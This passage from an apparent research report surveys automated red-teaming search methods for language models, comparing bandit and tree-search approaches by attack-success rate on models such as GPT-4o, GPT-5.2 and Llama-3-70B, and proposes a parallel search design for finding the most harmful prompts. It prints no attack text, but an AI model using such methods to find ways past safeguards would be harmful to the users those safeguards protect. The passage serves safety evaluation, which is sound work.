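Methods in this family already exist for language models, but they choose from lists, pools or growing collections of prompts instead of a fixed tree of cells. Lee and colleagues score inputs from a fixed pool, and *Red-Bandit* selects a style of attack. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) decides the order in which to try 30 known methods. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instructs an attacking model by combining a harmful request with a tactic, both drawn from large collections.

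| Method | What it chooses | What it rewards | Budget | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Inputs from a pool of up to a million | A classifier's score for offensiveness, minus a penalty for similarity to earlier finds | 20,000 queries | 10.3% of queries succeeded, against 0.8% for random draws |
| *Red-Bandit* | One of ten styles | A safety model's verdict on the response | 10 attempts per request | 93.3% of requests succeeded on GPT-4o, against 82.4% for the best earlier method |
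| *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* | The order of 30 methods | Whether the attempt succeeded | 5 attempts per request | 77.6% of requests succeeded on GPT-5.2, against 77.0% for a fixed ranking |
| Zymet and colleagues | One of 500 random combinations per attempt | A judge's yes/no verdict | 10,000 attempts | 45.0% of attempts succeeded on Llama-3-70B, against 8.8% for random combinations |

Lee and colleagues come closest to P3. They use a Gaussian process, which predicts an input's score from the scores of similar inputs and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. They measure similarity with an embedding, so they assume smoothness as a general tendency instead of a strict limit near the maximum. They replace P1 with the goal of finding many different failures, and the tree in P2 with a pool. Their large gain over random draws shows that scores of past inputs can guide a search, at least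 on BlenderBot-3B, the old chatbot used for the figures in the table.

*Red-Bandit* drops P2, P3 and P4, because ten styles are few enough to try one by one. Its headline result is weak evidence about the bandit, since the method also trains a specialised attacker for each style. A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B measured the bandit's contribution by comparing it with random choice of style. With the trained attackers, 58.7% of the 104 test requests succeeded on the first attempt with the bandit and 55.8% with random choice. That is 61 successes against 58, a difference that could easily be luck. Without the training, the bandit's advantage was larger, at 53 successes against 40.

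The method also does not reliably show which style is worst. Its two selection rules favoured different styles on GPT-4o. To identify the worst style, a team would need to test each one repeatedly with fresh queries.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling* shows when feedback helps. Its basic bandit uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate at random for each method and tries the methods from highest to lowest. This exploration lowered the success rate when the ranking from past tests was still accurate. On Gemma-4-26B, the fixed ranking succeeded on the first attempt for 59% of requests, compared with 49.8% for the bandit. When a safety filter protected GPT-5.2, the old ranking was no longer accurate, and the bandit succeeded within five attempts for 25.4% of requests, compared with 19% for the fixed ranking. With no past results, the bandit reached 64%, while a random order reached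 19%.

Changing the order of the requests also changed the bandit's success rate within five attempts by up to eight percentage points. Workers who each learned from their own share of the requests could therefore produce different rankings, so a team would do better to pool its results.

Zymet and colleagues provide indirect evidence of smoothness. The small neural network they use to predict which combinations will succeed learned faster from an embedding trained to place similar meanings close together than from one without that training. This would be surprising if similar combinations had unrelated scores. But the search can't support a claim about the worst prompt. In 10,000 attempts it considers at most 5 million of about 672 million combinations. It also stops using a combination once it has succeeded, so it doesn't measure how often that combination works.

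What it learned carried over between targets, though unevenly. After training on Llama-3-70B, it succeeded in 55.5% of attempts on Mistral-7B, almost as many as after training on Mistral-7B itself (56.7%). After training on Mistral-7B, it succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama-3-70B, compared with 45.0% after training on Llama-3-70B itself. Workers attacking different models may therefore have useful information to share, even though P6 fails.

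*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the algorithm most similar to HOO. It uses tree search to find questions that a model answers wrongly. Each node is a question, and its children are new questions that another model generates from it. The search favours nodes that it has rarely tried or whose children often cause failures. Since a node is a single question instead of a cell, no fixed set of cells covers the space, and the selection rule has no smoothness term. On Llama-3.1-8B, between 71% and 90% of the generated questions produced wrong answers, depending on the subject, compared with 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, an earlier automated method. Questions with checkable answers also avoid much of the judge bias found in red-teaming. But Huang and colleagues want to map many kinds of failure, and a high failure rate does not mean that the search has found the worst question.

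None of these studies measures how much several coordinated workers gain over one. Lee and colleagues select queries in batches of inputs that differ from one another, and workers could divide each batch, but they use batches to save computation and do not report a speed-up. "Multi-agent" red-teaming usually does not mean parallel search. For example, *Learning to Coordinate* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) improves how agents with different roles pass information within a single test case, but does not divide the search space among them.

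### A design the theory can justify

A red team could borrow HooVer's main advantage by searching over numbers instead of text. The design would have six steps:

1. Choose two or three numbers that a program can set exactly when it builds a prompt, such as the length of the preceding conversation or the position of a request in a long document. Use one fixed generator for the rest of the text.
2. Measure average scores on a coarse grid and then on one twice as fine. Use the results to set the smoothness constants, with a margin for error.
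3. At each level of the tree, have a program list every query that is due and divide the list among the workers.
4. Collect the results at the end of the level, drop the weak cells and split the others.
5. Retest the best few settings with fresh queries and a different judge, and have people read the responses.
6. Spend a reserved part of the budget on random samples.

The next table separates what a proof supports from what the team has to judge for itself.

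| Part of the design | Supported by proof | Matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and generator | Nothing | Whether they can produce the worst prompts |
| Smoothness constants | With correct constants and accurate averages, the search never drops the best cell | Whether the pilot data justify the constants |
| Dividing the cells | The guarantee is the same whoever makes the queries, if P5 and P6 hold | Whether the target and judge treat all workers alike |
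| Sharing at each level | The number of exchanges grows only with the logarithm of the total number of queries | Whether the tree is worth using instead of a fixed grid |
| Retesting | Fresh queries remove the inflation that comes from selecting high scores | Whether the second judge has different blind spots |
| Random sampling | A limit on the share of prompts that are worse than the worst one sampled | How much to reserve, and where to draw the samples from |

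The pilot in step 2 is a small version of the grid test for smoothness. If the largest difference between neighbouring settings does not shrink on the finer grid, the team should give up on the tree. With two parameters, grids of 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 settings would take 59,200 queries at 185 queries per setting. Each average would be accurate only to about 0.1, so the pilot would miss small jumps, and the constants could be wrong even if the pilot found no problem with them.

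The number of parameters has to be small because each added parameter increases the number of evaluations needed. The following figures extend the dial example to more dimensions, assuming that the score falls linearly from a single peak, with a slope of 1, and that each level halves every parameter's range. They are worst-case totals of evaluations for the whole team, with a 5% chance of failure and the tighter guarantee of $3\nu_1\rho^h$.

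| Parameters | Tree search, loss of 0.1 | Fixed grid, loss of 0.1 | Tree search, loss of 0.05 | Fixed grid, loss of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82,000 | 43,000 | 381,000 | 383,000 |
| 2 | 1.4 million | 0.9 million | 6.6 million | 17 million |
| 3 | 22 million | 18 million | 111 million | 675 million |

For a loss of 0.1, the grid is the better choice because it needs fewer queries and only one exchange of results. For a loss of 0.05 with two parameters, the tree needs less than half as many queries as the grid. A hundred workers would each make about 66,000 queries and share results six times. With three parameters, even the tree needs more queries than most teams can make. A real search would usually need fewer queries than these worst cases, but a team that stops earlier loses the guarantee.

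In step 3, a program assigns the work instead of a manager model. Agents can duplicate work even when they share notes, so Zhang and colleagues added an Advisor to assign experiments. But *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that teams of ten agents with a manager did worse at every budget on three tasks than teams without one, and also worse than independent agents. The workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. A fixed list of queries avoids most of this waiting. Fast workers still wait at the end of each level, but the program can shorten the delay by giving them queries that slower workers have not started.

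Agents may be more useful for step 1, which involves thinking of parameters worth testing. In the same experiments, a team of ten agents that shared findings freely scored 79.0 on one machine-learning task, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten independent agents, and eight of the twelve tasks showed the same pattern. None of the tasks mentioned was red-teaming, so using such a team here is only a reasonable guess.

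The random samples in step 6 that come from inside the search space test the constants. After finishing a level, the team has an upper limit on the harm score at every setting. If a random setting reliably scores above that limit, at least one of the premises is false. Samples from outside the space, such as prompts from other generators or real users, show what the chosen parameters leave out.

For example, the team could draw 299 prompts at random from a wider source and send each one 470 times, for about 141,000 queries. It could then say with at least 90% confidence that no more than 1% of prompts from that source have a harm score more than 0.1 above the highest average it observed. Like the rule of 59, this requires no smoothness assumption, but it doesn't limit how harmful the worst prompts could be.

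*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) offers a more ambitious way to interpret a search that finds nothing. Pedrielli and colleagues point out that most searches for failures in engineered systems provide no guarantee once the budget runs out. Their algorithm divides the input space into regions, fits a separate Gaussian process in each, and estimates the probability that failures remain and where they might be. It assumes that the same input always produces the same output, and its estimates depend on how well the fitted models match the system. A red team could use these estimates to decide where to search next, but should base any claim about the remaining risk on the random samples.
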